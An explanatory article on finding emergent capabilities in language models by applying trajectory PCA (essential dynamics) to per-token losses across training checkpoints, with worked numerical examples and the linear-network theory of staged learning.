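# Finding emergent capabilities from a model's training trajectory

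## What does it mean to discover a capability that nobody tested for?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. During training it acquires abilities that nobody programmed, such as closing brackets, adding numbers or translating. Developers usually discover these abilities by running the model on a benchmark suite, a fixed set of tasks chosen in advance, and looking at the scores. Some researchers instead start from the record of how a model's outputs changed during training, look for changes that stand out, and then ask what ability, if any, explains each one.

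A benchmark suite measures only what someone thought to include. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, acknowledged that we probably do not know the full range of tasks that language models can do from a few examples in the prompt, because nobody explicitly includes those tasks in training. Some abilities also take a form that no test designer would have guessed. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A test of modular addition would have recorded the right answers but not the method.

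### What a training record contains

Suppose a researcher trains a small transformer, the usual architecture for language models, for 50,000 steps, each of which adjusts the network's weights slightly. Every 500 steps, her script saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so she ends up with 100 checkpoints. She tests every checkpoint on the same probe set, which consists of 1,000 tokens, each with the text that precedes it, all kept out of the training data. For each token, she measures the per-token loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the preceding text. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if *p* is 0.01, it is about 4.6.

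She ends up with a table of 100 rows and 1,000 columns. One row locates one checkpoint in function space, where a model is a point given by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs and its weights play no part. Two networks with very different weights that make identical predictions on the probe set sit at the same point. Going down the rows in order, the point moves, and its path is the training trajectory. (The term also covers the sequence of checkpoints itself.)

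Many training logs keep only the average of each row, which can hide large changes on a few tokens. Suppose ten of the 1,000 tokens go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.9 between two checkpoints. The loss on each of those ten drops by 4.5, but the average drops by only 0.045, which is easy to mistake for noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the same effect in real training runs, where individual abilities can arrive abruptly while the overall loss declines smoothly. One proposed explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, each quickly, but at different times because some come up in the data far more often than others. A breakthrough is a sudden improvement of this kind on some of the examples, whether or not it is visible in the average.

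### Emergence with scale and emergence during training

"Emergent" has two meanings in this literature. The standard definition of the first comes from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Their plots have scale on the horizontal axis, mostly measured as training compute, and each point is a different finished model. GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until it reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, needed 68 billion.

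The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Then Google scaled PaLM, a model of the same general design, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. GPT-3's developers had looked hard at the problem and still drawn the wrong conclusion from the smaller models.

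In the second sense, an emergent capability is one that appears in a single model over a short stretch of training, so the horizontal axis is the training step. This is the sense that matters for reading a training trajectory. The two senses are easy to confuse because both curves are flat and then steep, and because the best-known objection to the first sense initially seems to refute the second too.

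### Are the jumps real?

That objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, who argued that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Let the per-token loss of a model with *N* parameters fall smoothly with size, for instance as (*N*/*c*)^α with α negative. The probability of getting a single token right is then

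$$p = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

which changes smoothly too. An exact-match test on a five-token answer, however, requires all five tokens to be right, and if the errors are independent the chance of that is *p*⁵. As *p* climbs from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the exact-match score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*), meanwhile falls in even steps from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Errors in real models are not independent, as the paper admits, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

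Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea by re-scoring GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by edit distance, which gives credit for partly correct answers. The jumps turned into steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities Wei had marked as emergent appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. They also made an ability appear emergent in small image networks by counting a reconstructed image as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

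The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can hide gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they had found the loss improving in small models whose task scores were still near random. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues responded by testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of partly trained models, on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve markedly once the training loss fell below a certain threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps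 disappear by using the Brier score, so changing the metric removes the jump on some tasks but not others. Du and colleagues went on to redefine emergence by training loss instead of size, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. That brings the two meanings closer together, since the loss falls both when a model gets bigger and when it trains for longer.

Another reply is based on architecture. According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a certain retrieval problem at a given difficulty, and re-scoring will not help a model with one layer too few. This establishes that real thresholds of scale can exist. However, the task is constructed, and further work is needed to show that any of the published jumps are of this type.

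The most useful recent evidence links the two kinds of emergence. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and with ten random initialisations per size. In one of their tasks, a sequence runs from 1 to 9 and starts again, and the model has to supply the second 9. The probability of the right token stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the initialisation. Some of the smallest models never made the jump, all of those with 160 or 410 million parameters did, and larger models made it earlier on average. If every model trains for the same number of steps, this alone will produce a plot in which small finished models lack the ability and large ones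 have it, even though the abrupt change happened during individual training runs.

There is reason for caution because each main test used a single prompt, and most of the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the leap could have been fairly gradual between two of them. Probability is a continuous measure, but plotting it can still hide early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on such a plot, yet it lowers the loss by almost 7. The stronger evidence comes from an intervention on the transformer's attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head's attention pattern specifies how much it draws on each position. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the checkpoint just after the leap into the one just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance,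 which the choice of metric cannot explain.

In 2026 the question is still open, but it has narrowed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the metric first, using continuous scores, and looking for internal measures that move before the visible jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the critique and therefore looks for discontinuities in continuous measurements of the network's internals. Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some of the reported cases but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples. They leave open which of these transitions reflect a real change of mechanism. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*,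 Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) would settle each case by looking for a compact internal mechanism that accounts for the ability and checking that intervening on it changes the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have never been tested this way.

The metric argument applies only partly to training trajectories. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a per-token loss that changes smoothly and explain how a coarse score could make that change look abrupt. Their explanation doesn't cover cases where the loss on particular tokens itself drops suddenly during a single run.

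### Induction heads

The standard example of such an event is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern by finding its earlier occurrence in the context. Given the sequence A B C A B, it makes the model predict C. This requires two heads. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of C carries the label "comes after B". At the second B, the induction head matches the current token against those labels, puts most of its attention weight on the position of C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. The same circuit works on names, code and nonsense strings because it doesn't depend on what A, B and C are.

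Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 how induction heads arise. They measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from having more text to go on, as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that they studied 34 transformers, and that every one with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training. The benefit of context rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there.

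Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues also tested the cause by changing the architecture to supply the previous-token step directly. One-layer models then acquired this kind of in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier. But Barez and colleagues also cite later work in controlled settings, where many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually and only the sum of their contributions looks sudden.

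However, whoever invented the in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, needed some idea of what they were looking for. The researcher with her table of 1,000 columns has no such score, but she could notice that several dozen columns fall at the same time and that the corresponding tokens all repeat something from earlier in their passage.

### Items that improve together

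The approach relies on the possibility that items that improve together share a cause inside the model. If they do, one can group the items first and then work out what they have in common, which may be something nobody had a name for. A mode of variation is a pattern across the probe set along which the measurements change together. Principal component analysis is one way to extract these modes, by replacing many correlated measurements with a few composite ones.

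A toy experiment supports the assumption that examples which improve together do so for the same reason. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads to transform a string of 16 bits, where each output bit depended on a different set of three input bits. The overall loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops. When they split the loss by output bit, each drop corresponded to the model learning the rule for a single bit. At the drop they examined most closely, two attention heads went from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating on the relevant inputs, and all the examples of that bit improved at once. The assumption is harder to check in natural language, where the rules aren't known in advance.

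It can also fail, because nearly everything improves early in training, related or not. Word frequency is another confounder. Chang and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, followed a million held-out tokens through five training runs and found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. Two unrelated words that occur about equally often could therefore have very similar learning curves.

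A discovered pattern could therefore be at least three different things. Suppose forty columns in the researcher's table drop together around step 6,000, and all forty tokens are the endings of names that appeared earlier in the passage. She may have found a behaviour, if the model now completes repeated strings in general, including strings unlike any in the probe set. She may have found the trace of a mechanism, in this case the induction heads. Or she may have found a regularity of the data, such as people's tendency to repeat a name they have mentioned, or merely that these forty tokens are about equally common.

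New mechanisms, new behaviours and patterns in learning curves do not always appear together. A mechanism can develop well before the behaviour it supports. In modular addition, for example, the circuit that generalises grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed near chance. The heads that carry out an algorithm can also change during training while the algorithm itself persists. And a regularity in the data may produce the same pattern in the learning curves of very different models trained on the same text. Such a pattern reveals something about the text, but much less about what any one of those models can do.

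Developmental interpretability is the research programme that has pursued these questions most directly. It studies how structure forms in a network during training, whereas most interpretability work examines the trained network. Kendiukhov compares the difference to that between embryology and anatomy. The programme draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. Its aim has been safety from the start. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, describes it as building tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities". If a dangerous ability can arrive within a short stretch of training, a clean test result from an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence that the final model lacks it, and a warning from the training record would be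 very useful. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for such warnings so far is retrospective. Researchers have identified a mechanism in the finished model and then gone back through the saved checkpoints to find its beginnings.

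## How is a training trajectory projected onto its main modes?

The researcher's table is too large to read by eye. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises such a table with a few weighted sums of its columns, chosen to keep as much of the variation as possible. Trajectory PCA, also called essential dynamics, applies this method to measurements taken along a training trajectory. Each sum corresponds to one mode of variation, and plotting it over training shows when that mode changed.

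### The algorithm

1. Choose a probe set of *n* items and keep it fixed.
2. Run each of the *T* checkpoints on the probe set and record one number per item, for instance the per-token loss.
3. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per checkpoint and one column per item.
4. Subtract from every column its own mean.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix.
6. See which items carry the most weight in each component, and plot every checkpoint's position on that component against the training step.

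Step 4 centres each column, leaving only the item's departures from its own average. Without this step, the largest component would mostly describe fixed differences in how hard tokens are to predict. A rare surname, for example, might have a loss near 8 for the whole run, while the word after "in front" has a loss near 1.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) in step 5 writes the centred matrix *X* as a product of three simpler matrices,

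$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

Each column of *V* is a principal component. It is a list of *n* weights, one per probe item, and these weights are the loadings. The squares of the loadings in one component add up to 1, and different components are at right angles to each other. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much the checkpoints spread out along each component. The columns of *U* contain the corresponding time courses, rescaled to unit length. To find the position of checkpoint *t* on component *k*, one multiplies each centred measurement by its loading and adds up the results:

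$$s_k(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} X_{ti} V_{ik} = \sigma_k U_{tk}.$$

This number is the checkpoint's score, and the scores plotted against the training step form the PC-over-time curve.

The first component (PC1) is the direction in function space along which the checkpoints vary most. PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to PC1, and so on. The explained variance of component *k* is σₖ² divided by the sum of the squared singular values. *Comparative Molecular Modeling Study of Arabidopsis NADPH-Dependent Thioredoxin Reductase*, a study of a plant enzyme, describes the same procedure as a least-squares fit, in which PC1 is the straight line that best fits the trajectory and each further component gives the next best direction. The researcher's 100 checkpoints can produce at most 99 components, however many tokens she uses, because the centred rows add up to zero.

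The sign of a component is arbitrary. Multiplying all its loadings and scores by −1 leaves the data unchanged, so one needs the loadings to interpret whether a curve rises or falls. The simplest way to read them is to sort the items by loading and look at both ends. If the probe set has some structure, one can also average the loadings within groups of items. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule, with 16 outputs to predict in each sequence. They averaged the absolute loadings at each of the 16 positions and found that the averages for PC2 were largest at the third, fourth and fifth predictions. From this they knew where in a sequence to look for the change, but not what the change was.

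### An example with four items and two capabilities

A small example shows how to interpret the components. Suppose a model learns two capabilities, A and B, and the probe set has two items for each. The loss on A1 and A2 falls from 3 to 1 after the first checkpoint, and the loss on B1 and B2 does the same after the third.

| Checkpoint | Loss on A1 and A2 | Loss on B1 and B2 | PC1 score | PC2 score |
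|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Each A column has a mean of 1.5 and each B column has a mean of 2.5. After centring, each A column is 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and each B column is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5. The SVD gives PC1 a loading of ½ on all four items. The score at the first checkpoint is therefore ½(1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2, and the four scores are 2, 0, 0, −2. PC2 has loadings of ½ on the A items and −½ on the B items, so its scores are 1, −1, −1, 1.

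The squared entries of the centred table add up to 12. The squared PC1 scores add up to 8 and the squared PC2 scores to 4. PC1 therefore explains 67% of the variance and PC2 the remaining 33%, so the two together reproduce the table exactly.

PC1 tracks general progress and falls whenever anything improves. PC2 measures how far A is ahead of B, so it changes when the model learns A and returns to its starting value when the model learns B. Neither component is a capability. Someone who read the PC2 curve as one might report a behaviour that appeared at the second checkpoint and vanished at the fourth, when the model had learned both A and B and kept them.

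This happens because PCA requires the components to be at right angles and their scores to be uncorrelated over the run. The curves for A and B have a correlation of 1/3 because both fall over training, so PCA cannot return them as they are and instead returns their sum and their difference. Real data will usually have the same problem, since most losses fall during most of a training run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* that the components may not be directly interpretable in practice, even though one would like each to summarize the model's development meaningfully.

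### Rotating the axes

The information about A and B is still there, because both capabilities lie in the plane that PC1 and PC2 span. Turning the two axes by 45° within that plane gives

$$\frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad \frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\ 0,\ 0.71,\ 0.71),$$

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the loadings of PC1 and PC2. One new axis contains only the A items and the other only the B items. The scores turn in the same way. On the A axis they are 2.12, −0.71, −0.71, −0.71, a single drop after the first checkpoint, and on the B axis they are 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −2.12, a single drop after the third. Each axis now accounts for half of the variance.

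But every other angle fits equally well. If *S* contains the scores, *V* contains the loadings and *R* is any rotation, then *SV*ᵀ = (*SR*)(*VR*)ᵀ, so the rotated scores and loadings reproduce the same table. To choose 45° over 20°, the researcher has to assume something about what capabilities are like.

One such assumption is sparsity, meaning that each item depends on only a few capabilities. Varimax, a standard procedure from factor analysis, chooses the rotation that makes the squared loadings as unequal as possible, so that each axis has some large loadings and many near zero. In the example, turning the axes by an angle θ makes the squared loadings on the first axis (1 + sin 2θ)/4 for the A items and (1 − sin 2θ)/4 for the B items. The variance of the squared loadings is sin²(2θ)/16 on both axes. This is zero for the original components and greatest at 45°, so varimax recovers A and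 B. Varimax would work less well if most tokens needed several capabilities at once. For example, to predict the answer to an arithmetic word problem, a model has to parse the sentence and do the sum.

Another possibility is to require non-negative loadings. If acquiring a capability can lower the loss on an item but never raise it, all the loadings on an axis should have the same sign. PC2 violates this. When two axes are at right angles and have only non-negative loadings, no item can have weight on both, so only the 45° rotation qualifies in the example. Without the right angles, however, non-negativity is not enough to single out the true account. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't require right angles, can be applied to the reduction in loss since the first checkpoint, which is 0, 2, 2, 2 for the A items and 0, 0, 0, 2 for the B items. The true account fits these numbers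 perfectly, but so does one in which the model learns A, then loses it at the last checkpoint while gaining a skill that covers all four items. The assumption that acquiring a capability never raises the loss may also be false. In the linear regression model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, accuracy on typical inputs kept improving late in training while accuracy on unusually large inputs got worse.

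Independent component analysis looks for time courses that are statistically independent, meaning that none carries information about the others. That assumption fails in this example because the curves for A and B are correlated. It also seems a poor assumption for training runs in general, since capabilities that arrive in the same run share a downward trend in loss.

The researcher also has to decide how many components to keep before rotating them. If she kept only PC1, no rotation could separate A from B. If she kept 40 components from her table of 1,000 tokens, she would be rotating a lot of noise along with any structure.

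### What the researcher's choices change

The algorithm's output depends on several decisions the researcher makes before running it. The first is what to measure. Hoogland and colleagues define the method for any quantity that depends on the model's weights, then concentrate on the model's outputs for a fixed set of inputs. The columns could hold the weights instead, but the trajectory would then include movement that doesn't affect behaviour. The weight columns of separately initialised runs also don't correspond to each other, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order.

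Losses and outputs also capture different information. If the right answer is 5, predictions of 4 and 6 have the same squared error, so only columns of outputs can distinguish the models that made them. But a falling loss always means the model has improved on that item, while a change in output could be for better or worse. For a language model, the outputs are usually logits, the raw scores it assigns to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so some of the variation in logits may be meaningless. Using logits also produces many more columns. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the size that Hoogland and colleagues used, a probe set of 1,000 items would yield five million.

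The choice between measuring loss and measuring probability also affects which modes appear. Early in training, the loss can fall a great deal while probabilities barely change, so a mode that dominates an analysis of losses could be missing from an analysis of probabilities.

The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much each period of training counts. If the loss on an item drops once, by an amount *d*, and a share *p* of the checkpoints come before the drop, the variance of its column is *d*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when half the checkpoints come before the drop. The researcher's run has 50,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 500. If an ability appears just after step 500, only one checkpoint in 100 precedes it, and its column has about 4% of the maximum variance for a drop of that size. If she had spaced the checkpoints logarithmically from step 1, about 57% of them would precede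 it, and its column would have 98% of the maximum. But the column for an ability that appeared at step 25,000 would then have only about a quarter of the maximum.

Carroll and colleagues tested how checkpoint spacing affects the curves. They saved checkpoints every 100 steps for 150,000 steps and added more at logarithmic intervals, for a total of 2,203. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave curves similar to those from the full set, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave fairly different curves. They took this as a sign that different modes of variation dominate over linear time. An analysis of a training run should therefore include the checkpoint spacing, and a mode that appears with both spacings is more credible than one that appears with only one.

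Too few checkpoints can also create false features in the plots. Olsson and colleagues used a small number of checkpoints in their work on induction heads, and a sharp corner in their plots became a rounded bend in Hoogland and colleagues' plots, which had more checkpoints around it. Smoothing might also create false features, and Hoogland and colleagues averaged neighbouring checkpoints before looking for bends. They relied only on features that appeared at the same time in the plots of every pair of components.

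The main modes depend on how many items the probe set has for each capability. If the example had 20 items for A and two for B, with the same losses as before, PC1 would explain 92% of the variance instead of 67%, even though the model would be the same. Each B item would have only about 0.37 of the weight of an A item, and the PC1 curve would look much like A's own. A capability that affects one token in 10,000 therefore has little chance of appearing among the first few components of a random sample of text, even if the model learns it abruptly. This limits the method's ability to find unexpected capabilities, because the probe set must already contain enough items that depend on them.

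The number of items needed has to be found partly by experiment. Carroll and colleagues used 512 sequences for their main results, then repeated the analysis with 1, 4, 16 and more, and found that the curves were fairly stable from 16 upwards. But all those sequences came from a single regression task. Ordinary text is far more varied, so 16 passages probably won't be enough for a language model.

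Scaling the columns has a similar effect to changing the number of items. If the loss on the B items fell from 0.3 to 0.1 instead of from 3 to 1, the proportional improvement would be the same, but PC1 would explain 99% of the variance and consist almost entirely of A. Dividing each centred column by its standard deviation would restore the balance, but it would also give full weight to items that hardly change, whose fluctuations are mostly noise. Leaving the columns unscaled is reasonable when they share a unit and the size of the change matters, as it does for per-token losses. When the columns mix losses with accuracies or attention scores, some scaling is hard to avoid, because otherwise the choice of units determines which component comes first.

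### From proteins to neural networks

The name "essential dynamics" comes from the study of proteins. A protein simulation records the position of every atom at each moment, which produces a table much like the researcher's, with moments as rows and atomic coordinates as columns. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) simulated the enzyme lysozyme in a vacuum and in water. They found that most of the movement took place in an "essential" subspace of possible shapes with only a few dimensions. In the remaining directions the atoms jittered within a narrow range, and Amadei and colleagues regarded those directions as physically constrained.

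*Comparative Molecular Modeling Study* credits Garcia, rather than them, with first applying PCA to protein dynamics. Hayward's (2023) review of the field explains that the same calculation went under different names depending on the context. For example, it is called quasi-harmonic analysis when the protein is approximated as a harmonic oscillator, roughly a set of weights on springs.

Neuroscientists adopted PCA for recordings of many neurons at once, with each neuron's activity as a column. Carroll and colleagues trace their own version to 2005 work by Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan, who recorded populations of neurons during decision-making and analysed several trajectories together. According to Hoogland and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues were the first to use trajectory PCA to study how structure develops in transformers, in their 2022 work on induction heads. They applied it to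 models with up to 13 billion parameters, but most of the detailed analyses since have used very small ones.

The analogy with proteins is imperfect because training goes mostly one way. A folded protein moves back and forth around a stable shape, so a long simulation passes through similar positions many times. A model in training leaves its initial state and doesn't return, so each change usually contributes to the variance only once. Carroll and colleagues observe that the largest axis of variation in a time series typically reflects how far the underlying process has progressed, and in their transformers PC1 closely followed the loss. So while PC1 may well be a hinge opening and closing in a protein, in a training run it is more likely to be general progress, as in the example with four items.

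### Several runs on shared axes

Researchers often want to compare runs, for example to see whether a change in the training data altered what a model learned or only the order in which it learned it. This is difficult when PCA is done separately for each run, because PC2 in one run may be a different direction from PC2 in another, and even when the directions match, their signs are arbitrary.

Analysing runs separately can hide the fact that they learned capabilities in opposite orders. Suppose a second run in the example learns B after the first checkpoint and A after the third, the reverse of the original order. Analysed alone, it has the same PC1 scores as the original run, 2, 0, 0, −2. Its PC2 scores are −1, 1, 1, −1, which are the original scores with the sign flipped. Since the sign is arbitrary, the software may well draw the two curves identically.

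Joint trajectory PCA avoids this by stacking the tables of all the runs vertically, subtracting a single set of column means, and computing one SVD. This gives one set of loadings, so every run becomes a path on the same axes. If we add a third run that learns both capabilities between the second and third checkpoints, the three paths are as follows.

| Run | What it learns first | Position on (PC1, PC2) at checkpoints 1 to 4 |
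|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (2, 0), (0, −2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) |
| 2 | B | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 2), (−2, 0) |
| 3 | A and B together | (2, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (−2, 0) |

All three runs share a starting point and an endpoint. The first detours to one side, the second to the other, and the third goes straight across. PC2 is still not a capability, but its contrast is useful here because it shows where the runs differ. The unrotated components may therefore be more useful than the rotated ones for comparing runs.

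Every run must use the same probe items in the same order so that each column means the same thing across runs. This is easy when models differ only in their random initialisation or training data, but harder when two language models divide text into tokens differently, because their per-token losses refer to different pieces of text.

Carroll and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 runs of a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The runs started from the same weights but differed in how many distinct regression tasks their training data contained, from one to 32,768, plus one run with an unlimited supply. The probe set was 512 sequences from a task included in every run's training data, so that no model faced an unfamiliar kind of problem. Each run had 2,203 checkpoints and each sequence had 16 predictions, so the joint matrix had about 53,000 rows and 8,192 columns.

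Carroll and colleagues also used the shared axes to plot reference points for two known formulas that solve this kind of regression problem. One formula chooses among memorised tasks, and the other uses a general method that also works for new tasks. They computed each formula's predictions on the probe set and projected them into the same space as the checkpoints. They left these predictions out of the PCA so that the axes came only from the models' behaviour. A path that bends towards a reference point suggests that the model is starting to behave like that formula, at least on the probe set and in the components plotted. Two points can coincide in a plane and still be far apart in the directions that the projection removed, so it is worth also measuring the distance in the full function space, as Carroll and colleagues did.

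When runs are stacked, those with more checkpoints or whose outputs move further have more influence on the axes. If only one run out of 24 acquires a capability, the other 23 dilute the corresponding variation, which may end up in a component that nobody looks at. Analyzing each run separately is a useful check against this, since a mode that is prominent in only one run may reflect the kind of unexpected capability a researcher hopes to find.

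## Why would a network learn in separate modes?

PCA divides any training trajectory into components, whether or not the network learned in separate pieces. Theorists have proved that one simple kind of network does learn in separate pieces. Each pattern of correlation in the training data has its own learning curve, which a short formula calculates from the pattern's strength. There is no such proof for language models, only a conjecture called the quantization hypothesis.

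### A network simple enough to solve

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*₁ to get a hidden layer, then multiplies that by a second matrix *W*₂ to get its prediction. A single matrix, *W*₂*W*₁, could compute the same thing, but training two layers is more complicated because the gradient for each depends on the weights of the other. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that this training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Every point where the gradient is zero is either a best solution or a saddle point, from which moving in some direction still lowers the loss.

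Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved for the whole time course. They started from the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input goes with each output in the training data. Its singular value decomposition is

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

This is the same operation as in trajectory PCA, but applied to the training data instead of to checkpoints. Each term pairs an input pattern *v* with an output pattern *u*, and *s* is the strength of the association. Such a pair is a data mode. The solution requires several assumptions:

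- The network is linear and minimises squared error.
- The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. Correlations among the inputs would otherwise affect the learning too.
- The learning rate is small, so the weights hardly change from one example to the next and only averages over the data matter.
- The initial weights are small and balanced, meaning that the two layers carry each data mode equally strongly.
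- The initial weights are decoupled, meaning that each data mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer.

Under these conditions the data modes don't affect each other. Random initial weights don't satisfy the last two conditions exactly, so the modes compete for directions in the hidden layer. But small random weights nearly satisfy them, and the formula was still a good approximation in simulations.

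### The growth law

Let *u* now stand for the strength with which the network currently carries a data mode, and *s* for the mode's strength in the data. Saxe and colleagues showed that

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u),$$

where τ is a unit of time inversely proportional to the learning rate. The factor *s* − *u* is what the network still has to learn. The factor *u* is there because each layer learns through the other, so when both carry almost nothing, progress is slow even though the error is at its largest. Starting from *u*₀, the solution is

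$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0},$$

an S-shaped curve that rises from *u*₀ to *s*. It reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

Suppose the data contain one mode of strength 4 and another of strength 1, both starting at 0.001. The half-learning times are (τ/8) ln 3999 ≈ 1.04τ and (τ/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ. The network learns stronger modes first because the half-learning time is inversely proportional to *s*, apart from a slowly changing logarithm.

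| Time (in units of τ) | Strength-4 mode learned | Strength-1 mode learned | Remaining error, ½Σ(*s* − *u*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 43% | 1% | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.00 |

Both learning curves are smooth, yet the error falls in two steps with a plateau between them. A mode takes about 2.2τ/*s* to go from 10% to 90%, and a smaller starting value only lengthens the delay before this rise. With *u*₀ = 0.001, about 1.0τ passes between the strong mode reaching 90% and the weak one reaching 10%. With *u*₀ = 0.000001, it is 3.6τ. So the stages become more distinct as the initial weights shrink, although the curves remain smooth. Modes of similar strength would merge into one apparent stage. If the strengths were 4 and 3.5, for example, the half-learning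 times would be 1.04τ and 1.17τ.

The modes are learned at different times because the network has two layers. In a network with a single weight matrix, the factor *u* is missing, and every mode is half learned after about 0.69τ, regardless of its strength.

During a plateau, the network is near one of Baldi and Hornik's saddle points, where it has learned only the strongest few modes. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, in the limit of very small initial weights, the wait near each saddle grows with the logarithm of one over the weights' initial size, while the time to move to the next saddle doesn't grow. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A network with too few hidden units would stop early because it has room only for its strongest modes.

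### Animals and plants before species

A data mode is a statistical object, but it can also be a distinction that people recognise. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used a dataset with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. There are seven properties. All four items share one of them, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary or petals for the rose. Each item has its own input unit, which satisfies the whitening assumption. If every property is recorded as 1 or 0 and every mode starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times:

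| Data mode | Strength | Half-learning time |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animal or plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

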